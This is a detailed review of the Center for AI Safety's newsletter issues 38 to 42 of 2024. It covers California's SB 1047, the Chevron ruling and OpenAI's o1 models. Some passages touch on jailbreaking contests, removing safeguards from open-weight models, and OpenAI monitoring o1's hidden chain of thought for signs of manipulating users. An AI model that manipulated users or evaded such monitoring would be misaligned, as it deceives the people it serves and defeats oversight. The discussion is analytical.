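# The CAIS AI Safety Newsletter, July to September 2024: SB 1047 and OpenAI's o1

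## The newsletter, its publisher and the federal setting

The AI Safety Newsletter is a free publication of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco that researches AI risks, supports other researchers in the field and argues for safety standards. Dan Hendrycks, a machine-learning researcher, founded and directs CAIS. The organisation became widely known in May 2023, when hundreds of AI professors and the heads of leading AI companies signed its statement on the risk of human extinction from AI. Issues 38 to 42 of the newsletter came out between July and 1 October 2024. They followed SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models, through its last amendments and the governor's veto, and also covered OpenAI's o1 models, safety research, chips and federal politics.

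US tax law limits the lobbying that a charity such as CAIS may do. CAIS's sister organisation, the CAIS Action Fund, is a 501(c)(4), a type of nonprofit that can lobby freely. The fund dates from July 2023, according to Cause IQ, a database of nonprofits, and formally launched in Washington a year later. It describes itself as a nonpartisan group that works to keep the United States ahead in AI and to guard against AI-related threats to national security. Its senior policy counsel, Nathan Calvin, said on a podcast quoted by the technology site Pirate Wires (2024) that policymakers, including State Senator Scott Wiener, kept sending CAIS inquiries, and that CAIS wanted a body that could do more direct policy work. Wiener then asked the fund to co-sponsor SB 1047. In California, a co-sponsor is an outside group that helps to shape a bill and campaigns for it. The other two co-sponsors were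 Encode Justice and Economic Security Project Action, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten.

CAIS tells readers of the newsletter that they need no technical background. Each issue has two or three short stories, followed by a long list of one-line links to news, opinion and papers, and a narrated version is released as a podcast. The byline of issue 40 lists Corin Katzke, Julius Simonelli, Alexa Pan and Dan Hendrycks. AlexaPanYue's post history on the Effective Altruism Forum shows the same four on issues 38, 39 and 42, with a fifth writer on issue 42. In issue 42, *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, CAIS thanked more than 20,000 subscribers. The Center for AI Safety (2024) reported in its review of the year that the newsletter had more than 24,000 subscribers by December, triple the number a year before.

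Some terms recur in all five issues. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time, and developers usually need very large computing power to train one. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, written as a power of ten. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report to the government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its weights, as Meta does with its Llama models, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to score and compare models.

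The dates below come from the podcast feed of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*.

| Issue | Date (2024) | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| 38 | 9 July | The Supreme Court's Chevron ruling; "circuit breakers" for AI systems; China's AI and chip industry |
| 39 | 29 July | AI policy under a Trump administration; textbook chapter on safety engineering |
| 40 | 21 August | SB 1047; delay of Nvidia's Blackwell chips; whether safety benchmarks measure safety |
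| 41 | 11 September | Growth of computing power; a contest to jailbreak AI models; textbook chapter on machine ethics |
| 42 | 1 October | Veto of SB 1047; OpenAI's o1; textbook chapter on governance |

The textbook is CAIS's own *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society*, which Taylor & Francis published that December. The first summary divides risk into exposure, probability, severity and vulnerability, and recommends several layers of defence. The second assesses law, fairness, market forces and a "moral parliament" of ethical theories as guides for AI behaviour. The third covers company boards, national liability rules, treaties and the control of computing power.

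### Interests and disclosure

CAIS was reporting on a bill that its sister organisation, the CAIS Action Fund, had helped to write. Issue 40, *California AI Legislation*, disclosed in half a sentence that the fund was a co-sponsor, but did not explain how it was related to CAIS. One reader missed the disclosure and commented that people at CAIS seemed to have been involved in the bill and that the newsletter should perhaps make this clear. Issue 42 has a similar disclosure in brackets.

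The other two issues that touched on the bill have none. In issue 38, *Supreme Court Decision Could Limit Federal Ability to Regulate AI*, CAIS cited SB 1047 as an example of the legislation lawmakers should now write. In issue 41, *The Next Generation of Compute Scale*, it reported that the legislature had passed the bill and linked only to supporters: academics, employees of AI companies, a labour union, and experts who thought the bill could strengthen European regulation.

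CAIS was less open about its research and about a company called Gray Swan. In July, Issue 38 credited circuit breakers, a method for interrupting a model as it starts to produce harmful output, to "a new paper" without mentioning CAIS's part in it. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Short Circuiting* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024), the first version of that paper, gave CAIS as an affiliation for three of its ten authors, including Hendrycks. It also listed Hendrycks under a company called Black Swan AI. This was evidently an earlier name for Gray Swan, since Cygnet, the model the paper presented, became one of Gray Swan's first two products. CAIS's review of 2024 put circuit breakers first among its own research, so a distant connection is very unlikely to explain the omission.

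Gray Swan launched publicly on 16 July, and its website listed Hendrycks as co-founder and chief strategy adviser. On 19 July Pirate Wires, an outlet hostile to SB 1047, accused him of a conflict of interest. The bill then required outside audits of large models, and Gray Swan sold tools that could supply the data for them. Hendrycks answered that the audits would only check whether a developer had done what it said, and that Gray Swan did not plan to offer them. On 25 July Gray Swan (2024) announced that he would stay on as an unpaid adviser and give up his entire stake, which Astral Codex Ten put at about $20 million. The company took no position on the bill.

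Giving up the shares addressed the financial interest, but the newsletter still did not disclose that CAIS's director had helped found the company and continued to advise it. Two issues covered Gray Swan without mentioning any tie. Four days after Gray Swan's statement, CAIS listed the launch among the links in issue 39 and described the start-up in the company's own words. In September, CAIS ran a full story on Gray Swan's jailbreaking contest and called the strong performance of the company's models "good evidence" that the problem was more tractable than people had thought.

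The same gap in disclosure applied to a third organisation, Elon Musk's company xAI. Goldman (2024) reported in *Elon Musk’s xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI* that Hendrycks had advised xAI since 2023 for a salary of $1 a year. He told TIME that he held no equity in the company. Issue 41 opened with xAI's new supercomputer but did not mention his role. That November, CAIS praised Musk in *The Trump Circle on AI Safety* as a safety advocate close to Trump, and a reader commented that it should have disclosed Hendrycks's role.

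### Chevron and the case for new statutes

SB 1047 was a state bill, but it would have applied to every company doing business in California, and so to nearly every large American AI developer. Wiener agreed that regulating AI was a job for Washington, but he wanted California to lead because "Congress has a very poor record in terms of regulating the tech sector," as he told Bloomberg TV in an August interview reported by Fortune (2024). CAIS had made a more legal argument in issue 38, based on a Supreme Court decision of 28 June 2024.

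For forty years, federal courts had reviewed agencies' rules by a method from *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984). A judge first asked whether Congress had spoken directly to the question. If it had, the statute settled the case. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the judge had to accept any permissible reading by the agency, even if the judge would have read the law differently. *What Might the End of Chevron Deference Mean for AI Governance?* (Bullock, 2024) illustrates this with a dispute over electric motors. Congress had let the Department of Energy set efficiency standards for "small electric motors", and the department applied them to motors of up to 3 horsepower. A trade association objected that motors above 1 horsepower were not small. The court found the phrase ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable, so it upheld the rule.

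The Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). It held that the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. In the motor case, a court would now decide whether the best reading of "small electric motor" includes one of 3 horsepower. Judges may still consider an agency's view, but only to the extent that it persuades them, a practice known as Skidmore deference after a 1944 case. Where Congress has clearly given an agency discretion, courts must respect that and ensure only that the agency stays within its limits. Earlier decisions that upheld particular rules under Chevron still stand.

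CAIS concluded from this that federal agencies would struggle to apply old statutes to a new technology, that their AI rules would face long and uncertain lawsuits, and that lawmakers therefore had to pass AI-specific laws that explicitly gave regulators discretion. Bullock's analysis, which CAIS cited, supports most of this argument. He points to the Federal Trade Commission, whose power over "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" rests on wording from 1938, and expects challenges to the use of that power against AI to succeed more often. CAIS also adopted his remedy, which is for Congress to grant the discretion explicitly. Congress could, for example, authorise the Department of Commerce to define "frontier model", and a court would then decide only whether the definition fell within that authority.

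The argument does not hold for its example, SB 1047. Chevron governed how federal agencies interpreted federal statutes, whereas SB 1047 was a state bill with a state regulator. The ruling that overturned Chevron therefore had little or no bearing on the bill, as Hyperdimensional's *What Overruling Chevron Means for AI* pointed out about a week before issue 38 appeared. A California statute also could not give discretion to the Federal Trade Commission. A looser version of the argument is still plausible, namely that states will write their own rules if federal ones become rarer. *Blockbuster SCOTUS Ruling Will Push Privacy and AI Laws Into the Hands*, written by lawyers and published on JD Supra, predicted such a patchwork of state laws.

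Commentators also disagreed about how much the ruling would weaken federal AI policy. Axios expected any federal guardrails to become harder to pass and enforce, and noted a second decision that let businesses challenge much older rules. Hyperdimensional expected a slower and smaller effect. The Supreme Court had not relied on Chevron since 2016, and agencies could turn to guidance and advisory memos, which fall outside the formal rulemaking that Chevron covered. Deference had also helped agencies deregulate, as when the Federal Communications Commission undid its own net neutrality rules under Trump. The main federal requirement on frontier models, the reporting duty in Biden's order, rested on the Defense Production Act, which Hyperdimensional read as plainly allowing it. The order ended because of an election, before any court had struck it down.

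### The forecast for a Trump administration

CAIS covered the election in issue 39, *Implications of a Trump Administration for AI Policy*, published two weeks after Trump picked J.D. Vance as his running mate. Its firmest prediction, based on a promise in the Republican platform, was that Biden's executive order on AI would be repealed. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

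CAIS based its broader expectation of looser rules on the views of people around Trump. Vance had accused large technology companies of exaggerating the risks of AI to win regulation that would stifle competitors, and had defended open-weight models. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz were about to give large sums to Trump's campaign, and had named Biden's order as one of their reasons. CAIS sensibly noted that Vance had also praised Lina Khan's antitrust work at the Federal Trade Commission and might oppose "Big Tech" more than regulation. CAIS was right about the broad direction. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for removing rules that slow AI development, and the White House later targeted state laws as well.

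The prediction of faster military AI drew on reports that Trump's allies were drafting an order for a series of "Manhattan Projects" in military technology, and on the influence of Jacob Helberg, an adviser to the defence contractor Palantir. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. These contracts fit the prediction, but the trend had started before Trump took office. By November 2024, Meta had opened its models to US defence users and Anthropic had joined with Palantir to supply Claude to defence and intelligence agencies.

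Export controls were CAIS's main example of policy that both parties shared. Trump had restricted sales of advanced chip technology to China in 2020, and Biden had added his own controls in 2022 and tightened them a year later. That history was accurate, but the forecast was least accurate on export controls, because the second Trump administration loosened them. In May 2025 it rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, a late Biden measure that would have capped chip exports to much of the world, and allowed sales to Gulf states. In December it permitted Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China, as CAIS reported in issue 67.

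CAIS also claimed that AI safety was, and should remain, bipartisan. It cited Republican sponsors of AI bills, a bipartisan working group in the Senate, and a poll in which majorities of both parties preferred "taking a careful controlled approach" over moving as fast as possible to make America the first country to get extremely powerful AI. CAIS did not name the pollster. The poll's wording also favors the cautious answer, since few people will say they oppose being careful. The result is little evidence of how a voter or a senator would treat a particular bill.

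A better test came in 2025, when Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into that summer's budget bill. CAIS had not raised the possibility of such a ban in issue 39. The Senate's Byrd Rule keeps policy provisions out of budget bills, so the Commerce Committee made the ban a condition of receiving federal broadband money. The Senate parliamentarian then limited the condition to $500 million of new funds, excluding the $42.45 billion already appropriated, and a state might well have given up its share and regulated anyway. Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, both Republicans, worked out a five-year compromise, but Blackburn abandoned it and joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell in an amendment to strike the provision. The amendment passed 99 to 1, with Cruz voting in favour, as CAIS recounted in *Senate Removes State AI Regulation Moratorium*. This is stronger evidence of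 common ground than the poll, though the senators were defending the right of states to regulate AI at all, and many of them had no particular interest in catastrophic risk.

In December 2025 the White House tried again, this time without Congress. Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which called for a single federal framework in place of state AI laws and directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge those laws in court. According to Noah Farnsworth, state attorneys general warned that the order could displace state powers over consumer protection and civil rights, and members of Congress called it an "end-run" around the legislative process and introduced bills to limit it. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and states have continued to legislate. Later that month, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act, a law on the safety of the largest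 AI models.

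## California's SB 1047: amendments, passage and veto

SB 1047 was an earlier and stricter attempt at a law like the RAISE Act. Wiener introduced it on 7 February 2024, and legislators amended it ten times before it reached the governor, so some of that summer's criticism was about wording they had already removed. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, has a copy of the final text, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024).

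### What the bill required

The bill would have applied to "covered models". Until 2027, these were models whose training used both more than 10²⁶ operations and computing power worth more than $100 million at average cloud prices. From 2027, California's Government Operations Agency could have changed the operations threshold, but the $100 million threshold would only have risen with inflation. In issue 40, CAIS described covered systems as costing over $100 million "to develop", which is slightly too broad, since salaries and data did not count.

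The bill set separate thresholds for fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new data. A company that fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3×10²⁵ operations and spending more than $10 million would have become the developer of a new covered model, with all the duties that involved. The original developer would also have had duties for "derivatives" of its model, such as unmodified copies. A copy fine-tuned with less computing power than the threshold counted as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this excluded a copy that someone fine-tuned for $50,000 to remove its safeguards, which can hardly have been intended.

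The duties aimed to prevent "critical harm" that a covered model or derivative caused or "materially enabled". Critical harm included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from either cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or a model that, with little human oversight, did something that would be a serious enough crime if a person did it. Other comparably serious harms also counted, but harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not.

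Before training began, a developer had to secure the model against theft and tampering and be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of the training and every copy it controlled. It also had to write and publish a safety and security protocol, with redactions for public safety and trade secrets. The protocol had to describe how the developer would test for dangerous capabilities, which safeguards it would use and when it would shut the model down, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer had complied.

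Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable critical harm, and keep records that would let a third party repeat the tests. The developer also had to take reasonable care over safeguards, and could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. The developer judged that risk itself and did not need a state agency's permission.

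From 2026, an outside auditor would check compliance every year. A senior executive would have to sign an annual statement of compliance, and the developer would have 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights, to the Attorney General. The bill would also protect employees who reported dangers, including from models too small for the bill to cover.

The Attorney General could sue for damages, court orders and fines. A fine for breaching the safety duties could reach 10% of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For the $120 million model above, the maximum fines would be $12 million and $36 million.

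### The August amendments

Wiener made the largest changes to the bill on 15 August 2024, when the Assembly Appropriations Committee passed it 11 to 3. Several were in response to requests from Anthropic, which had offered in July to support the bill if he amended it. CAIS listed four of the company's requests in issue 40 and reported that the committee had made "significant amendments", but did not say which requests Wiener had granted. The table compares the requests with the final text. It takes the bill's earlier wording mainly from *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a June hearing.

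| Anthropic's request | Before August | Final text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fines unless a violation causes harm or an imminent risk | Fines possible without harm | Fines for breaching the safety duties require harm or an imminent risk | Met for developers' safety duties |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division, a planned new regulator | Division sets thresholds, accredits auditors and reviews certificates | No division; an existing agency sets thresholds, guidance and audit rules | Met in part |
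| Delete customer checks by cloud providers | Providers must identify customers who buy enough computing power to train a covered model | Same duty | Not met |
| Remove perjury and criminal penalties | Developers certify compliance under penalty of perjury | Developers submit a statement, with no perjury clause | Met in full |

The changes to enforcement were narrower than the table may suggest. Cloud providers and auditors could still be fined where no harm had occurred. The Attorney General could still ask a court to stop a developer before anyone was hurt, though Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* notes that California courts grant such orders only against a threat of irreparable injury. The Frontier Model Division's main tasks moved to the Government Operations Agency, and the board overseeing them grew from five members to nine.

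CAIS left out what was probably the most important change of wording. The June version required a protocol that gave "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final text required the developer to take "reasonable care" to avoid producing one. A developer might be unable to give assurance about the result when nobody fully understands the technology. The new standard concerned the developer's conduct instead, so a developer that tested thoroughly and still missed a danger would have had a good defence, and a court could compare its precautions with those of companies making similar models. Calvin noted that reasonable care is the most common standard in existing liability law. The change made the bill easier to defend but reduced what it added, since developers arguably owed such care already.

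One amendment increased public disclosure. Under the earlier bill, developers would have sent their protocols and audit reports to the Frontier Model Division. The amended bill removed the division and required developers to publish redacted versions of these documents.

In a letter to Newsom on 21 August, the day issue 40 came out, Anthropic (2024) said that the amended bill was about halfway between the original and the version Anthropic had suggested. It said the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that it was not certain of this. The letter carries some weight because Anthropic would have had to comply with the law. But the company had also helped to shape the amendments, and it already had a safety policy of the kind the bill required, so compliance would have been easier for it than for some of its competitors.

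### Supporters and opponents

The best argument for the bill was how little it required of companies that were themselves warning of serious risks. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024), deep learning pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, law professor Lawrence Lessig and computer scientist Stuart Russell called it the "bare minimum for effective regulation" and stressed that it created no licensing regime. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added that the risk assessments broadly matched what developers already claimed to do. On this view, the bill mainly turned voluntary promises into duties, so a company could not quietly drop them when a competitor got ahead.

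CAIS presented the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) as the bill's most prominent critic. The firm argued that the bill would stifle innovation, close small businesses and let China take the lead. The claim about small businesses is weak with respect to the bill's direct duties, because a company that spends $100 million on a single training run is not small. CAIS also correctly told unnamed academics with a16z funding that the shutdown duty did not cover copies outside the developer's control. One of them was presumably Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whose start-up a16z had backed and who had attacked the bill in Fortune that month.

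Li's broader objection was harder to answer. Small companies and universities depend on open-weight models that large companies give away, and a developer that might be held responsible for what strangers did with its model could decide to stop publishing weights. Wiener's amendments partly addressed this. Someone who fine-tuned a model for less than $10 million had no duties as its developer, and the original developer was responsible only for harm that its model had caused or materially enabled. But anyone who has the weights can remove a model's safeguards, and the developer cannot take the weights back. For a sufficiently capable model, reasonable care might therefore have meant not publishing the weights at all. Supporters could fairly reply that a model able to help kill thousands of people should stay private. The disagreement was about how soon such models would arrive, and how many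 harmless models developers would withhold in the meantime out of legal caution.

Other opponents preferred federal regulation. According to ThePrint, OpenAI said that the federal government should regulate AI and that the bill created an uncertain legal environment. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called the requirements premature and said they would duplicate federal efforts. Wiener had little faith in Congress, and later events supported his view, since Biden's reporting requirement for frontier models lasted only five more months.

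Several California Democrats in Congress also opposed the bill, including Nancy Pelosi, Ro Khanna and Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee. Lofgren had complained that it focused on hypothetical catastrophes and neglected harms such as misinformation and discrimination. A letter of 19 August published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024) welcomed the amendments but still found "substantial problems with the underlying construct of the bill". CAIS mentioned neither OpenAI's position nor the opposition in Congress, so readers of issue 40 could easily have thought the bill's opponents were mostly investors who had misread it.

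### Polls and votes

CAIS also reported that 66% of California voters did not trust technology companies to prioritise AI safety on their own, and that 82% supported the bill's core provisions. It did not say who ran or paid for the polling, or how the questions were worded.

Other polls on SB 1047 gave very different results depending on their wording. CAIS commissioned one from David Binder Research, which told respondents that companies would test for catastrophic dangers, such as attacks on the power grid or biological weapons, and add "reasonable safeguards". Support was 77%. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, told respondents in its poll that the bill would create a new regulatory agency, could cost small start-ups tens of millions of dollars in fines and might drive jobs out of the state. Only 28% were in favour and 46% were against. The Artificial Intelligence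 Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation, asked a shorter question in late August that still mentioned catastrophic harm, and found about 70% support. Californians probably did like the idea of mandatory safety tests, but the polls are much weaker evidence of whether they would have liked this bill after hearing both sides.

The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August by 48 votes to 16, according to the California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024). Two Republicans voted for it and seven Democrats against. The Senate had passed an earlier version by 32 to 1 in May, and it accepted the Assembly's amendments on 29 August by 30 to 9, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), a legislative tracker's history of the bill. CAIS did not give these figures in issue 41, but they mattered because overriding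 a veto in California takes two-thirds of each house. The Senate had reached that level, but the Assembly was six votes short of the 54 it needed, and the legislature never attempted an override.

### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. His main complaint was that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. Newsom (2024) wrote that this could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove equally or even more dangerous. This criticism has merit. The state could have lowered the threshold for training operations from 2027, but the $100 million cost threshold was fixed and would have excluded cheaper models however dangerous they became. The growing use of test-time compute, the computing power a model uses while answering, also makes the size of a training run a poorer guide to what the model can do. Supporters could reply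 that the threshold was meant to spare small developers, and that covering small models too would have further restricted the innovation Newsom wanted to protect. Wiener complained in his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, that Newsom had faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far.

Newsom also objected that the bill took no account of whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions". Regulating AI by how it is used makes sense for software that screens job applicants or helps doctors. It suits the dangers in SB 1047 less well, because a general chatbot that can give precise instructions for a biological weapon is dangerous whatever its developer intended. Newsom also overstated the burden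 on basic functions. The duties fell on the model's developer, and a business that used the model to summarise its emails would have had none.

Newsom's last objection was that the bill lacked a basis in "empirical evidence and science". Wiener called this "patently absurd", since leading AI researchers had helped to write it. That reply relies on the researchers' authority, and in 2024 there was little direct evidence that any model could cause harm on the scale the bill described. A better answer is that the bill would have made developers run tests and keep the results, which is how a state would get such evidence. Newsom also praised the work of the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body then developing guidance on AI risks. SB 1047 required developers to consider that guidance and the state's own rules to be consistent with it.

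In issue 42, CAIS summarized Newsom's veto message as a complaint that SB 1047 was "not comprehensive enough", and quoted the passages on model size and high-risk settings. It left out his objection about evidence and his concern for innovation, so he appeared to be asking for a stronger law. It reported Wiener's view that the veto made everyone less safe, but omitted the parts of the message most useful to the bill's supporters. Newsom had agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" before acting. He had also written that California might well need its own rules if Congress did nothing, and promised to work with the legislature on a new approach.

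### The laws that followed

Newsom asked a group of experts to advise him on what that approach should be. Its leaders were the political scientist Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the computer scientist Jennifer Chayes and Li. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, took no position on particular bills. It recommended more transparency from developers, outside assessment of risks, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents, all of which SB 1047 had contained in some form. It found training compute the most attractive threshold among those based on a model's cost, but said it was best combined with other measures. This gave some support to Newsom's criticism, but little reason to stop using training compute.

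Wiener then wrote SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The new law has the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

| Provision | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Models above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for developers whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes, for the large developers |
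| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Yes | No |
| Shutdown capability | Yes | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes, from 2026 | No |
| Customer checks by cloud providers | Yes | No |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

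The main objections in Newsom's veto message also apply to SB 53. It does not cover small models, and its rules do not depend on whether a system makes critical decisions or handles sensitive data. The dollar threshold for training is gone, but the revenue test exempts a small company with a very powerful model from the heavier duties. The burden on developers changed most. SB 53 requires them to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks and allows penalties if they break their own published plans, but it does not define when a model is too dangerous to release. The size threshold therefore probably did not decide the veto, or at least Newsom could accept it once the duties were lighter.

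The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 resembled SB 1047 more closely than SB 53 did. It would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Hochul signed it only after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The amended act keeps the 72-hour deadline for incident reports and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Outside audits, which SB 1047 would have required at the largest AI companies from the start of 2026, took longer to return. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster, but the audits do not start until 2028. California took up auditing again in 2026 with two bills. SB 813 began as a plan for state-approved private bodies to certify AI models, and AB 1405 began as a proposal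 for a public register of AI auditors.

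## OpenAI's o1 and the growth of computing power

OpenAI released two models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024, while Newsom was still deciding whether to sign SB 1047. The first was an early version of o1, a stronger model that OpenAI did not release until December, and o1-mini was a smaller model in the same series. The Center for AI Safety covered the whole series under the name o1 in issue 42. All the exam results it reported were for the full o1, which readers could not yet use.

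### How o1 worked

A language model such as GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, first learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous body of text, a stage called pretraining. For o1, OpenAI added large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem and training makes it more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward, such as a correct answer. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), this taught o1 to write a long "chain of thought" before answering. In it, the model splits a hard problem into easier steps, corrects its mistakes and changes its approach when one fails. OpenAI did not disclose which problems it used, how it scored the attempts or how much computing power the training took.

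Users saw only a model-written summary of the chain. OpenAI gave several reasons for hiding the full text. It wanted to be able to monitor the chain in future, for example for signs that a model was manipulating the user, and this works only if the chain is a faithful record. OpenAI therefore avoided training the chain to follow its content rules, and then did not want to show users text that might break them. It also mentioned user experience and "competitive advantage". Monitoring is a good reason to avoid that training but a weaker reason to hide the chain from outside researchers, who could have helped with the monitoring, so the commercial motive probably mattered a good deal.

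### The scores in issue 42

The figures below come from OpenAI's launch post. Codeforces hosts online programming contests. AIME is a 15-problem exam for the best high-school mathematicians in the United States, and GPQA Diamond is a set of very hard questions in biology, chemistry and physics.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codeforces, rank among human competitors | 11th percentile | 62nd percentile | 89th percentile |
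| AIME 2024, one attempt per problem | 9% | 45% | 74% |
| AIME 2024, most common answer in 64 attempts | 13% | 57% | 83% |
| AIME 2024, answer chosen from 1,000 attempts | Not given | Not given | 93% |
| GPQA Diamond, one attempt per question | 51% | 73% | 77% |

CAIS copied the numbers correctly, but coding and mathematics scores differed greatly between o1 and o1-preview. The preview version, which people could try that September, ranked at the 62nd percentile on Codeforces, far above GPT-4o but well below o1's 89th. The two versions scored almost the same in science.

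CAIS also reported that o1 "placed among the top 500 students" on AIME, without saying how many attempts that took. The claim is based on the score in the last AIME row, 13.9 problems out of 15. For that score, o1 produced 1,000 answers to each problem, and a second system that OpenAI had trained to score answers picked one. On a single attempt, which is all a student gets, o1 averaged 11.1, and OpenAI did not claim a top-500 place for that score. OpenAI also allowed 10 submissions in the Codeforces test, but said that this closely matched the contest rules.

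The GPQA claim was sound. OpenAI had recruited experts with PhDs to answer the same questions, and o1 beat them. CAIS left out OpenAI's caution that this did not make o1 more capable than a PhD "in all respects". CAIS also called MMLU, another benchmark, "math-related", but it covers 57 subjects, including law and American history, as *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought* noted. o1-preview scored slightly higher on it than o1. The new training had improved the model most on tasks where an answer can be marked right or wrong. Human raters preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o by a large margin for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not for some writing tasks, a result CAIS did not mention.

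### What a logarithmic scale means

The most important claim in OpenAI's post was about how o1's performance relates to computing power. Two charts showed its single-attempt accuracy on AIME rising steadily, one with the computing power used for training and the other with test-time compute, which the model uses while answering. Both charts plotted computing power on a logarithmic scale, so a straight line means that each multiplication of computing power by the same factor adds about the same number of points.

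As an invented example, suppose that a model scores 40% and that each tenfold increase in test-time compute adds 10 points:

accuracy = 40 + 10 × log₁₀(compute ÷ starting compute)

Compared with the starting score of 40%, reaching 50% then takes 10 times as much computing power, reaching 60% takes 100 times as much, and reaching 70% would take 1,000 times as much. The line must eventually flatten, because no score can exceed 100%.

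OpenAI did not publish the amounts of computing power behind its charts, but the AIME results show roughly how much more is needed to raise o1's score by making more attempts. Going from one attempt to 64 took about 64 times the computing power and raised the score by 9 points. Going from 64 to 1,000 took about 16 times as much again and added 10 points, although OpenAI also changed how it chose the answer, which may account for part of that gain.

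In a more extreme case, OpenAI trained a version of o1 further for a programming contest, the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. It scored 213 points, about the middle of the field, with the 50 submissions per problem that human contestants get. It scored 362, above the threshold for a gold medal, with 10,000 submissions per problem. This worked because the contest's marking identifies the correct program among thousands of wrong ones. Extra attempts are worth much less for tasks without such a marking scheme, such as giving legal advice or writing a business plan.

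CAIS described the result as "more efficient scaling". OpenAI's charts show the scaling, but not that it was efficient. The practical advantage of test-time compute is that a developer can save it for the questions that need it, whereas the developer pays for training once, up front.

### Safety ratings and the Preparedness Framework

CAIS reported that OpenAI had rated o1-preview and o1-mini "medium risk" after tests in cybersecurity, CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats), persuasion and model autonomy. OpenAI rated the models medium only for CBRN and persuasion, and low for cybersecurity and autonomy, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI classifies o1 AI models as "medium risk" for persuasion and bioweapons*. The persuasion rating meant that the models could write arguments about as convincing as those written by people, which earlier models could also do.

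The medium rating for CBRN was new, since GPT-4o had been rated low. CAIS explained it as meaning that models could now "meaningfully uplift experts in creating CBRN threats". OpenAI's narrower finding was that the models could help experts with operational planning for reproducing known biological threats, which it considered a medium risk because such experts already knew a great deal. It also judged that the models did not enable non-experts to create biological threats. CAIS left out this judgement, which matters more for the size of the danger because there are far more non-experts.

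OpenAI made these ratings under its Preparedness Framework, a voluntary policy with four levels: low, medium, high and critical. It rated each model before and after adding safeguards. Under the version in use in 2024, OpenAI could release a model only if its rating after safeguards was medium or below, and continue developing it only if that rating was high or below. o1-preview was therefore one level below the rating that would have barred its release. CAIS said that a medium rating did not trigger OpenAI's "procedural safety commitments", which was broadly right, but it did not explain what would have followed from a high rating.

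CAIS then forecast that a high rating, especially for CBRN, "may not be far off". The next system cards, the safety reports that OpenAI publishes with its models, gave no high ratings. OpenAI rated o3-mini, released in January 2025, medium for CBRN, persuasion and autonomy and low for cybersecurity, so only autonomy had risen. In April, OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card* reported that neither model reached the high threshold in any category. In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks. It treated the system as high for biological and chemical risks as a precaution, without firm evidence that it had crossed the threshold. The forecast was vague, but ten months is a fair reading of "not far off".

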